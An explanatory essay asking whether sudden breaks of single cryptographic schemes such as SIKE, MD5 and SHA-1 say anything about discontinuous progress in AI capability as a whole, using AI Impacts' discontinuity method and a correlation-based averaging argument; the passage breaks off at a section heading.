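# Whether sudden breaks of single cryptographic problems say anything about AI capability as a whole

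## The question, and what averaging does to a jump

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates by setting an attacker a problem that takes too much computation to solve. RSA, the first practical public-key system, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is very hard, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. Designers express the difficulty in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of security should take about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could manage, and each bit lost halves the number of steps.

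Nobody can guarantee that such a problem will stay hard. Cryptographers trust a scheme once enough people have tried for long enough to defeat it and failed, but the mathematician Jeffrey Hoffstein warned in Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) that somebody may still find a new algorithm tomorrow. A break is an attack that defeats a scheme with much less computation than its designers claimed was necessary. According to the same article, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, broke a scheme called Rainbow in a weekend after looking at the underlying mathematical problem from a different angle. Rainbow had already reached a late round of a US government competition for new standards.

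Some people take such events as a precedent for AI. They reason that one idea suddenly solved a problem experts had studied for years, and that AI research also depends on ideas, so AI might advance suddenly too. An early version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant remarked that technology almost always improves in small steps, and another suggested listing the exceptions. Someone proposed ciphers, because designers may believe that an attack needs 2^256 steps when 2^24 or fewer are enough. Asked for a real case, the commenter named Nimbus, whose designer expected attackers to have to try all 2^128 keys. The actual attack needed about 2^10 steps, a loss of 118 bits of security, plus the encryptions of 256 messages of the attacker's choosing. But the commenter also said that this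 rarely happens to ciphers that have been around for a long time, and Nimbus was broken less than a year after publication.

The usual reply is that a cipher is only one problem. When people say that AI has become more capable, they usually mean aggregate capability, a single figure that combines performance on many tasks. If one task out of a hundred suddenly becomes easy, the other ninety-nine stay the same and the figure hardly moves. Whether this reply works depends on a few assumptions, most of which are easy to miss until you write out the sum.

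### Two readings of a break

Breaks enter arguments about AI in two quite different roles, and people slide between them.

Beullens, a human cryptographer, broke Rainbow, so the break is relevant to AI only by analogy. It shows that a single idea can suddenly advance a technical field, and AI research might advance the same way. One could object that the fields differ, for example in how many tasks one idea affects.

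In 2026 AI systems began to find attacks themselves. One of their targets was HAWK, a digital-signature scheme that remained a candidate for a US standard until 29 July 2026, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Such a break is evidence of what the AI that found it can do. In a passage from 29 July quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote of "a massive new public cryptanalysis capability" and thought the timing good, because the world is just now choosing replacements for RSA and related schemes. His point is about what AI systems can now do and does not depend on an analogy between ciphers and AI research.

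The confusion does its damage when somebody reads the size of a break as the size of an advance in AI. Bits lost measure how far the scheme fell. Suppose that each new model is slightly better at cryptanalysis than the last, and that a certain weakness takes a certain amount of skill to find. Model after model fails completely, then one succeeds, and the scheme collapses in a day although nothing sudden has happened to the models. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same point with boats, which can improve steadily for a long time and still cross a threshold on the day one of them can reach the next island. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI with human-level ability across the board.)

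Showing that the AI itself had jumped would require comparing it with its predecessor. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces a reply in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, said that "discontinuity" usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. On this view, a sudden change during the training of a single system matters only if the finished system ends up far ahead of the last one.

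### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the best machine five years ago reached 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

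The group records any jump of more than ten years and calls it large if it exceeds a hundred. It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

This measure works badly for ciphers. It needs at least two earlier data points, and Nimbus is very unlikely to have had them, since the decisive attack came within a year. An old cipher may cause a different problem. If nobody has improved on trying every key for twenty years, the past rate of progress is zero, and any improvement equals infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets aside cases that start from zero for this reason. So a dramatic collapse may have no meaningful size in years. A scheme against which attacks had slowly improved for decades would be a much better test case.

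The answer also depends on which curve one fits to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. If one fits a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential, the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

The group applied this method to 38 historical trends for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020. It picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts are something like an upper bound. Twenty of the 38 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and twelve had a large and robust one. Such large jumps were still rare, at about one per trend per thousand years. Two of the trends concerned AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest. Neither showed a ten-year jump, even when the neural network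 AlexNet entered the image contest in 2012, though the contest's earlier trend was only two years long.

Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more. Six trends tracked how well a product did its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and these had two jumps, neither of them large. This is decent support for the idea that broad measures move more smoothly than narrow ones, though six trends are few, and a measure of how well a product does its job is not an average over many jobs.

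AI Impacts had seen no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely for AI as a whole than the very low rate for all technologies suggests, but it called the question open. One argument it found weak is that intelligence comes down to one simple algorithm, so whoever finds it gains nearly everything at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, and discontinuities have still been rare. At the time, it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years. The later count of 88 makes jumps look somewhat less unusual, even though it came from hand-picked trends.

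### Christiano's ten per cent

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, argued in writing about how smoothly AI would improve. Christiano expected performance to grow fairly continuously and predictably. Yudkowsky pictured general intelligence starting to work once enough pieces were in place. In the comments on one of these discussions, a reader gave the averaging reply.

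The reader wrote that inventing an algorithm often reduces the computation a task needs from n^k to n^k′, where n is the size of the input and k′ is smaller than k, and sometimes reduces an exponential amount of computation. Christiano would presumably say that such jumps smooth out in aggregate. But why think that they happen at a level so far below that of progress towards transformative AI?

Christiano doubted that the jumps were common. Even on problems with small research communities and little money, big jumps seemed rare at input sizes that ordinary computers can handle. In fields like graph algorithms or convex optimization, people get to "a pretty OK algorithm quite quickly" and then progress is slow. Christiano allowed some exceptions, such as an improvement that happens to cross a threshold somebody cares about. If the old method guarantees 87% of the best possible result and the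 new one 92%, a user who needs at least 90% sees an enormous speed-up. Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps, and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. The 10% shrinks further if one is strict about what people care about.

The reader had sorting in mind, where merge sort and radix sort are much faster than bubble sort and insertion sort on long lists. But the history the reader then looked up shows no long period of slow sorting followed by a leap. Clerks and machines already used radix sort on the 1890 US census, and in 1945 John von Neumann wrote down merge sort while Konrad Zuse independently wrote down insertion sort. The reader conceded much of the point. Performance is more continuous than ideas, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and more ideas.

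The reader did not give up the point about the early stretch, in which a field goes from nothing to a pretty OK algorithm. The exchange left open whether transformative AI will rest on an idea with such a stretch, so that a decent version soon follows the idea, and whether ideas themselves arrive discontinuously. The cipher example suggests that these are the right questions. Nimbus was broken in its first year, and old ciphers are rarely broken like that, which looks a lot like fast early progress followed by slow progress.

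The 10% is a guess, and Christiano acknowledged the limits of their own knowledge of algorithms. For comparison, large robust discontinuities made up 16% of logarithmic progress on average in the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied. Selecting trends prone to jumps raises that figure, and excluding jumps worth less than a century of progress lowers it, so the agreement may be partly luck. A small share of progress can still be a large jump. If attacks on some problem improve by 100 bits in all, 10% of that is 10 bits, and gaining 10 bits in one step is a thousandfold speed-up.

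Christiano's answer also relies less on averaging than one might expect, because an average has little to smooth if single problems seldom jump. The averaging argument is needed only where single problems do jump, as in cryptography.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose a benchmark averages the scores of 100 equally weighted tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. If one task goes from 0 to 100 overnight, the average rises by one point.

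If the average had been climbing by five points a year, that one point equals about ten weeks of ordinary progress. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have to raise the average by 50 points at once, for example by taking fifty tasks from 0 to 100 or by adding 50 points to all hundred. The number of tasks an idea improves at about the same time therefore matters as much as how much it improves each one. An idea that adds 20 points to each of sixty tasks lifts the average by 12, even though no single task improves dramatically.

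The general case needs two quantities. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gain on one task over some period, that is, how far the gain typically strays from its expected value. Let ρ be the correlation between the gains on any two tasks: 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the sum of n gains consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average gain:

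σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If the tasks are unrelated, only the 1/n term remains, and averaging a hundred of them cuts the spread to 0.10σ. The averaging reply assumes this case. With ρ = 0.25, averaging a hundred tasks leaves a spread of about 0.51σ, which is no better than averaging four unrelated tasks.

| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
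| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.38σ | 0.57σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.24σ | 0.51σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.22σ | 0.50σ |

Adding tasks stops helping quite soon. As n grows, the spread falls towards σ√ρ but not below it, because averaging cannot cancel the part of the gain that all tasks share.

Suppose every task in the benchmark starts at 0 and has a 1% chance of going to 100 in the coming year. The expected gain in the average is one point, however the tasks are related. If they are independent, the chance that the average gains ten points or more is below one in a million. If a single discovery would unlock all of them, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that the average goes from 0 to 100. Nobody could tell these two cases apart by looking at one task, because its chance of jumping is 1% in both.

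Language models' performance on different tasks is certainly correlated to some extent. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 publicly available models and found that a small number of underlying dimensions accounts for performance across benchmarks. This suggests a common factor, a shared source of ability that makes scores on different tasks rise together, so ρ = 0 is a poor assumption.

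The shared part does not necessarily move in jumps. In Ruan's data, several abilities that had seemed to emerge abruptly followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from smaller models alone. A common factor can grow steadily, for instance because companies spend steadily more on computing power, and then all the tasks improve together and the average stays smooth. Also, even if scores are correlated across a hundred existing models, the next new idea may not improve all tasks equally. The average would leap overnight only if the tasks shared a source of ability and that source changed suddenly. Yudkowsky's picture includes both conditions, while Christiano could accept a great deal of correlation and reject only the suddenness.

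### Scale, weights, and things nobody averages

The one-point result also depends on using a score capped at 100. A score in bits of security can move much further. Suppose a hundred ciphers have 128 bits of security each, and one falls to 10 bits, as Nimbus did. On a pass-or-fail score, attackers go from 0% to 1%. In bits, the average drops by 1.18, from 128 to about 126.8. If attacks on these ciphers had been improving by a tenth of a bit a year, that drop equals almost twelve years of progress, so one break still clears the ten-year threshold when averaged over a hundred ciphers. Averaging the speed-up factors instead gives about 2^111, nearly all of it from the one broken cipher.

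A capped score can also hide jumps. If scores on a 100-point benchmark have been rising by ten points a year, the whole scale covers only ten years of progress. A jump worth ten years of progress could show up only if scores went from 0 to 100 in one step. In a fast-moving field, the lack of such jumps on capped benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that progress is smooth.

Equal weights are a choice too. If the tasks have weights that add up to one, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/n in the formula. If one task has half the total weight and the other ninety-nine share the rest equally, the spread of the average is 0.50σ even with no correlation, almost the same as for the equal-weight benchmark with a correlation of 0.25. People's interests are often this uneven. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per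 kilogram of explosive, but no clear progress in the cost of explosive power. Whether 1945 was a discontinuity depends on which of these measures one cares about, and cost was not most people's main concern.

Some totals depend on a single part rather than on any kind of average. If a hundred locks guard a hundred doors to the same room, a burglar who breaks the worst lock can get in, even though the average lock is as good as ever. But if all hundred locks are on one door, breaking one still leaves the burglar outside. Work can resemble the single door. When one step is a bottleneck, a leap in any other step changes little until the bottleneck improves.

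AI Impacts considers a version of this called uneven skills. To replace a person in a job, a machine must be at least adequate at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at most parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be superhuman at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that machines rarely have to replace people all at once. Drivers have used computers for navigation for years, so navigation will not jump when cars drive themselves. The group grants that this does not apply to every skill. A computer that reacts very fast but steers badly cannot make a human driver react faster, so its speed has little effect on driving until it steers well enough to drive the car, and then the full benefit arrives at once.

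## SIKE, 2022: a break that stayed within one family of schemes

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the other public-key schemes in wide use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a public competition for replacements in December 2016. One entrant was SIKE, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. SIKE was one of the isogeny-based schemes. The cryptographer Martindale notes in an overview of the field that these schemes were slow but had the smallest keys of any family.

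NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its post-quantum cryptography standardization process on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*). On 30 July, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that recovered SIKE's secret keys within a day on a single processor core. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and advised against using it.

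### What SIKE hid and what it published

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, together with a rule for adding two solutions, or points, to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this addition. Each isogeny has a degree, which roughly measures how complicated its formulas are, and chaining isogenies multiplies their degrees. A map of degree 3^137 can therefore be a chain of 137 isogenies, each of degree 3. Anyone who knows the chain can compute the map quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find a chain given only the first and last curves.

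SIKE builds on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public curve. Alice takes a secret walk of *a* steps of degree 2, Bob takes a secret walk of *b* steps of degree 3, and each announces the curve they reach. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's curve, and both arrive at the same final curve, which is their shared secret.

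Alice's directions refer to points on the starting curve, so she can't use them directly on Bob's. Bob therefore also publishes where his secret map sends two agreed points, which lets Alice translate her directions to his curve. Alice does the same for Bob. An eavesdropper thus learns both ends of Bob's walk, its degree, and the images of the two points. Cryptographers call these images torsion-point information.

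Cryptographers had known for years that the extra information in SIDH public keys might be dangerous. In 2017 Christophe Petit used it to break lopsided variants of SIDH, in which one party's degree is larger than the square of the other's. In *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020), de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues broke a version for groups of six or more people, but stressed that SIKE itself was unaffected. In SIKE the two degrees are about equal. The best known attack on it was still a generic search from both ends of the walk, which takes about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where p is a large prime that fixes the scheme's arithmetic.

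### How the attack used the extra points

Bob's secret in SIKEp434, the smallest proposed version, amounts to a number with 137 digits in base 3, so it has 3^137, or about 2^217, possible values. But an attacker who could test each digit separately would need only a few hundred guesses, as with a combination lock that clicks whenever a digit is right. Castryck and Decru built such a test from a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before SIDH existed.

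Kani's theorem concerns two isogenies that start from the same curve. Under mild conditions, they combine into one larger map from one pair of curves to another, and the degree of this map is the sum of the two isogenies' degrees. A pair of curves is a two-dimensional object, but only about 10/p of the two-dimensional objects of the relevant kind are pairs.

The attacker guesses the next digit or two of Bob's secret and follows Bob's walk that far. The rest of the walk is an unknown isogeny of known degree. The attacker then constructs a second isogeny, choosing its degree so that the two degrees add up to a power of 2. Bob's published points let the attacker compute a larger map that combines the two isogenies, even without knowing Bob's. This map ends at a pair of curves if the guess was right and almost certainly at something else if it was wrong, which the attacker can check by testing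 whether a single determinant is zero. The attacker keeps the right guess and goes on to the next digit.

The first digits are the hardest to recover, because suitable degrees are scarce at the start and the attacker may have to guess several digits at once. For SIKEp751, the largest version, the first six of 239 digits took almost two hours of the three and a quarter hours total.

小貫 (2022) lists the running times of the attack's first version in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, Japanese lecture slides. Castryck and Decru give the times for the final version. Much of the speed-up came from better arithmetic in Magma, the mathematical software they used.

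| Version of SIKE | Claimed NIST security level | Earlier attack, p^(1/4) steps | New attack, first version | New attack, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 2^108 | 62 min | 10 min |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2^126 | 2 h 19 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 2^152 | 8 h 15 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 2^188 | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

Level 1 means roughly as hard to break as the standard cipher AES with a 128-bit key, and level 5 as hard as AES with a 256-bit key. The step counts in the table somewhat understate the difficulty before the break, since the generic search also needs an enormous amount of memory.

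Ten minutes on a 2.6 GHz core is about 2^40 clock cycles, so SIKEp434 lost at least 68 bits of security. SIKEp751 lost more than 140. Larger keys would not have prevented the break, because going from the smallest version to the largest multiplies the work of the old attack by about 2^80 but the time of the new one by only about 20.

How many years of progress this jump represented depends on the measure. The exponent of 1/4 had not moved from 2011 until the 2022 attack, so AI Impacts' method would divide by zero. Another measure is how lopsided a variant of SIDH had to be for anyone to break it. That threshold had been coming down since 2017 as the ideas advanced in several steps, and the 2022 attack brought it to the balanced case that SIKE used.

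### Which schemes fell with it

At first, SIKE seemed repairable by changing its starting curve. Castryck and Decru could construct their second isogeny easily because that curve has an extra symmetry, which yields isogenies of degree u² + 4v² for whole numbers u and v. Craig Costello, one of SIKE's designers, had suggested in 2021 that a random starting curve could serve as a precaution if attacks of this type ever extended to SIKE.

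This defence lasted less than two weeks. On 8 August 2022 Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted an attack that also worked on random curves, though much less efficiently. They had found the two-dimensional approach independently. However, Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project with similar ideas, according to Maino, Martindale and colleagues (2023) in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their method also recovers Bob's secret directly from the larger map, without guessing digits.

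Three days later, Robert's *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* removed the dependence on the starting curve. Every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, and those squares can be used to construct a map of the required degree on four copies of any curve, even if its symmetries are unknown. Combining this with four copies of Bob's map gives a map in eight dimensions, and the attack then runs in polynomial time for all SIDH parameters. Robert proved this, whereas Castryck and Decru had relied partly on plausible but unproved assumptions.

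The schemes damaged were those that published such points. Castryck and Decru say their attack lowers the security of several other schemes built on SIDH or on similar assumptions, including B-SIDH, SHealS and k-SIDH. Robert's version of the attack completely broke another scheme, Séta, and ended hopes for a secure SIDH in higher dimensions.

The attack did not break two well-known isogeny schemes, the key exchange CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign, because neither reveals the information it needs. *MCSI* (2026), which presents a scheme of the same type as CSIDH, explains that CSIDH sends only a single number identifying the curve at the end of the walk. The general problem of finding a route between two curves remained as hard as before.

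M-SIDH and FESTA fall in between, because they publish the two points only after multiplying them by secret numbers. In *A Polynomial Time Attack on Instances of M-SIDH and FESTA*, Castryck and Vercauteren broke some instances of both and remarked that CSIDH leaks information similar to these disguised points. So the boundary between broken and unbroken schemes does not exactly match whether they publish points, and it could still move.

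The attack did not apply outside the isogeny family because the other schemes contain no secret isogeny. Lattice schemes rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, code-based schemes on the difficulty of correcting errors in what looks like a random code, and hash-based signatures on functions that are hard to invert.

### The same mathematics as a building material

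Maino, Martindale and colleagues already hoped that their methods would be fast enough to have constructive uses. The methods that reveal a secret isogeny can also help people compute one they want to share. In a 2023 talk, Robert compared the attack to interpolation, in which a few known values of a function determine the rest. Before 2022, computing an isogeny quickly required its degree to be a product of small primes. For a degree N with a large prime factor, the standard method took time proportional to N, which is infeasible for numbers of cryptographic size. Robert's technique gives every isogeny over a finite field a compact description from which anyone can compute it efficiently.

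Designers have since built new schemes on the mathematics that broke SIKE. One is POKE, an encryption scheme that uses higher-dimensional isogenies and whose speed *POKEx* (2026) analyses. The same mathematics has helped SQIsign, a close relative of SIKE, whose newer versions compute with two-dimensional isogenies. In May 2026 SQIsign was among nine signature schemes that advanced to the third round of a further competition, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

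The constructive uses extended the insight's reach considerably beyond the broken schemes, but this took years. The attacks spread from SIKE to every choice of SIDH parameters in twelve days. The constructive uses needed new designs, fast software and further research, and they arrived one at a time. On a yearly chart of what isogeny-based cryptography can do, the attacks would appear as a sudden drop and the new schemes as a more gradual rise.

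### Counting the candidates

In July 2022 NIST had just selected four schemes for standardization and kept four more under study. Counting only what the attack on SIKE changed, the eight look like this:

| Family | Schemes | Standing before the attack | Standing after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices | Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon | 3 | 3 |
| Codes | BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC | 3 | 3 |
| Hash functions | SPHINCS+ | 1 | 1 |
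| Isogenies | SIKE | 1 | 0 |
| All | | 8 | 7 |

The unbroken share of the eight schemes fell from 100% to 87.5%, a visible drop only because there were so few schemes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a test on which none of five AI models broke SIKE, counts 63 schemes from the competition that NIST did not select. Adding the five it eventually selected makes 68, and one break lowers the unbroken share of those by about 1.5 percentage points. An average in bits again moves more, falling by 11 bits if all eight schemes start at 128 bits and SIKE drops to 40.

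The same insight weakened SIDH, B-SIDH, SHealS, k-SIDH and Séta, and broke at least SIDH and Séta outright. Averaging over these five schemes would have done little to smooth out the effect of the break, because they shared the feature that the attack exploited. In the averaging formula, the correlation between them was high, while SIKE had almost no correlation with the lattice, code-based and hash-based schemes.

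Alagic and colleagues write that NIST wants to avoid a single breakthrough leaving it without a usable standard for key exchange, which is why all four fourth-round candidates relied on problems other than lattices. In March 2025 it selected HQC, a code-based scheme, to supplement the lattice-based Kyber. The competition lost little partly because NIST had deliberately diversified its candidates. This makes the small loss weaker evidence about AI benchmarks, whose makers do not usually choose tasks to prevent one idea from improving many of them at once.

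NIST's set had a larger shared weakness than the SIKE break revealed. Three of the eight schemes rely on lattices, so an equally general attack on lattice problems could have broken all three at once, reducing the unbroken share from 100% to 62.5%.

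## MD5 and SHA-1, 2004–2005: one method against several hash functions

Several widely used hash functions shared a weakness of this kind. A group led by Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University broke four of them in August 2004 and a fifth, SHA-1, six months later.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, 128 bits for MD5 and 160 bits for SHA-1. Software uses this value as a fingerprint of the message. A digital signature usually covers only a document's hash, because signing the whole document would be slow. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Collisions always exist, since there are more possible messages than hashes, so designers try to make them too hard to find.

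Anyone can find a collision by hashing enough random messages. k messages form about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−n for an n-bit hash. A match therefore becomes likely after roughly 2^(n/2) messages, or 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact average as √(π/2) · 2^(n/2), which an attack must clearly beat to count as a break.

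### How the method works

The method is easiest to follow on MD4, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1990. MD4 keeps an internal state of four 32-bit words and mixes a block of sixteen message words into it over 48 steps. The steps form three rounds of sixteen, and each round uses every message word once, one per step.

The attacker starts by choosing a difference between two messages. In *Cryptanalysis of the Hash Functions MD4 and RIPEMD*, Wang, Lai and colleagues used pairs that differ by fixed amounts in three of the sixteen words. The difference enters the state at step 2, spreads, and cancels out by step 25. The same three words reintroduce it at step 36, and it cancels out again at step 41. The two messages have the same state from then on, so they produce the same hash.

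Whether the difference takes this route depends on the values of individual bits. In its first round, MD4 combines three state bits x, y and z by the rule "if x is 1, take y, otherwise take z". A difference in y passes through if x is 1 and disappears if x is 0. The attacker can work through the steps this way and list the bit values required, which for MD4 gives 122 conditions. A random message meets all of them with probability 2^−122, which is far worse than searching at random.

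The attack works because the attacker can construct messages instead of picking them at random. Each of the first sixteen steps uses a fresh message word, so the attacker can choose the state after each step and calculate the word that produces it. This satisfies every condition in the first round and raises the probability of success to 2^−25. The attacker can also correct most conditions in the second round, for example by changing five consecutive words so that their effects cancel in the first round and flip a single bit in the second. After these corrections, between one attempt in 4 and one in 64 succeeds, and finding a collision takes fewer than 2^8 MD4 computations.

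Cryptanalysts had tracked differences through ciphers and hash functions for years. Wang's group also tracked the sign of each difference and the exact values of the bits involved, so they knew exactly what to repair in a message.

### What fell within six months

The group announced collisions for MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD at the Crypto conference in August 2004. RIPEMD runs two copies of MD4 side by side, so a message has to meet the conditions for both. Only one of the 30 differences the group selected could produce real collisions.

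Financial Cryptography's *Shandong team attacks SHA-1* (2005) reported the attack on SHA-1 on 16 February. SHA-1 mixes in its message over 80 steps, and its attackers combine many "local collisions", each of which introduces a difference and cancels it over the next five steps. Each local collision after the first round multiplies the work by about 2^3, so an attack can use at most 26 of them to beat 2^80. Earlier researchers had restricted where local collisions could start, because some patterns looked impossible in the first round, and these restrictions left them with too many. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005), in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, dropped the restrictions and found arrangements with as few as 25. They then had to construct a very complicated path of differences through the first round to make the seemingly impossible patterns work.

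| Hash function | Best collision attack before | Attack by Wang's group | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 2^20 | 2^8 | 12 |
| MD5 | 2^64 (random search) | about 2^37 | 27 |
| HAVAL-128 | about 2^29 | real collision | |
| RIPEMD | 2^64 (random search) | 2^18 | 46 |
| SHA-0 | about 2^51 | 2^39 | 12 |
| SHA-1 | 2^80 (random search) | 2^69 | 11 |
| SHA-256 | 2^128 (random search) | none | 0 |

SHA-0 is SHA-1's withdrawn predecessor and differs from it by a single rotation. The cryptographer Antoine Joux found the first real SHA-0 collision in 2004, independently of Wang's group.

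Excluding HAVAL-128, the functions in the table lost 18 bits on average. SIKE alone caused the whole fall in the average over NIST's eight candidates, but here five of six hash functions fell. Without RIPEMD, the worst case, the average loss would still be more than 12 bits, so averaging over hash functions would have done little to hide this jump.

The method was arguably more than a single idea, though. Wang had first attacked SHA-0 in 1997, and the SHA-1 attack also borrowed from work by Joux and by Eli Biham and Rafi Chen on near-misses and on collisions spread over several message blocks. The method seemed sudden to users of MD5, but it had been in development for at least seven years.

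### Why SHA-2 has held

The attack's success against several hash functions must depend on something more specific than their shared descent from MD4. Wang, Lai and colleagues list MD5, HAVAL, RIPEMD, SHA-1 and SHA-256 among the functions that follow MD4's design philosophy and have a similar structure. Yet nobody has published a collision attack on all 64 steps of SHA-256, the best-known member of the SHA-2 family.

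A large part of the answer is how each function stretches sixteen message words to cover all its steps. MD4 simply reuses them. SHA-1 calculates each new word from four earlier ones:

m_i = (m_{i−3} ⊕ m_{i−8} ⊕ m_{i−14} ⊕ m_{i−16}), rotated by one bit

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two words bit by bit. Under XOR, a given difference between two messages always expands in the same way, whatever the messages contain, so an attacker can plan the differences for all 80 steps in advance. SHA-2 uses a different rule, which Li (2025), in *Practical Collision on SHA-512*, gives as

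W_i = σ1(W_{i−2}) + W_{i−7} + σ0(W_{i−15}) + W_{i−16}

Here σ0 and σ1 each combine three shifted copies of a word, so one changed bit can become three. The additions produce carries that depend on the message. Differences therefore multiply faster and are harder for an attacker to plan.

Wang, Yin and Yu had drawn a similar lesson from the functions they broke. They concluded that more complicated message preprocessing made a function safer, but that SHA-1's preprocessing still spread differences too little and its simple steps helped the attacker.

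Mendel, Pramstaller and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Step-Reduced SHA-256*, showed where existing techniques stopped working on SHA-256 and had to invent a new kind of difference pattern to attack even a shortened version. By 2013 attacks covered 31 steps. The record stood for 12 years, until Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, reached 37 steps using automated tools that search for good patterns. Li, Liu and colleagues (June 2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, attacked 38 steps with a complexity of 2^104.3, but their method failed on 39 steps of SHA-256. Li, Liu and Wang (2024), in *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2*, attribute the slow progress to a design more complex than SHA-1's.

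SHA-2 is not immune to this style of attack. Cryptanalysts can steer a difference through a bit more than half of SHA-256's steps, but not yet through the rest.

### Discrete logarithms in 2013

Something similar happened in a different part of cryptography in 2013. Many public-key schemes rely on discrete logarithms. In a suitable finite field, raising an element g to a secret power x is easy, but recovering x from the result is hard. A finite field has p^n elements for some prime p, called its characteristic. In a large prime field, n is 1, p is very large, and the elements are remainders after division by p. In a field of small characteristic, p may be as small as 2 while n is large, and the elements are polynomials.

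Cryptanalysts use an exponent to describe how the running time of such attacks grows with the length of the numbers, from 0 for polynomial growth to 1 for exponential growth. For characteristic 2, the best exponent had been 1/3 since 1984. In February 2013 Joux lowered it to 1/4 for fields of small characteristic, and a group in Dublin independently found closely related methods. By June Joux, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé had an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

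Attacks on discrete logarithms need many equations between products of small factors, and collecting these used to take a lot of trial and error. The new algorithms use the fact that, over a field with q elements, the polynomial X^q − X splits into q factors X − a, one for each element a of the field. Substituting other expressions for X gives a huge number of equations with almost no work. This works for all fields of small characteristic. In 2014 Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel estimated that one system using such a field had only about 59 bits of security, although it was designed for 128.

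Ordinary whole numbers have no comparable identity, so the 2013 algorithms did not work against large prime fields, though this does not mean the older public-key schemes are safe today. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), researchers at the two companies found weaknesses that do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

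### How far an insight reaches

These cases suggest that an insight applies only to problems that share the structure it exploits. Wang's method needs differences that an attacker can control, Joux's needs a polynomial that splits completely, and the attack on SIKE needed published points. In each case, the problems with that feature were broken or weakened together, while related problems without it were not.

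I think it's partly fair to object that this is too easy to say afterwards, because one can always find some feature that a surviving function lacks. Someone who went by the family tree in 2004 would have expected SHA-256 to fall too. Financial Cryptography did better in February 2005, when it compared the work needed to attack SHA-0 and SHA-1 and guessed that SHA-256 "may be OK for now". That has held for more than 21 years, but it was one hedged guess. The condition is only useful in advance to someone who knows which feature the attack needs. For AI, that means knowing what different abilities have in common, such as the methods used to train them.

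### Many systems, one ability

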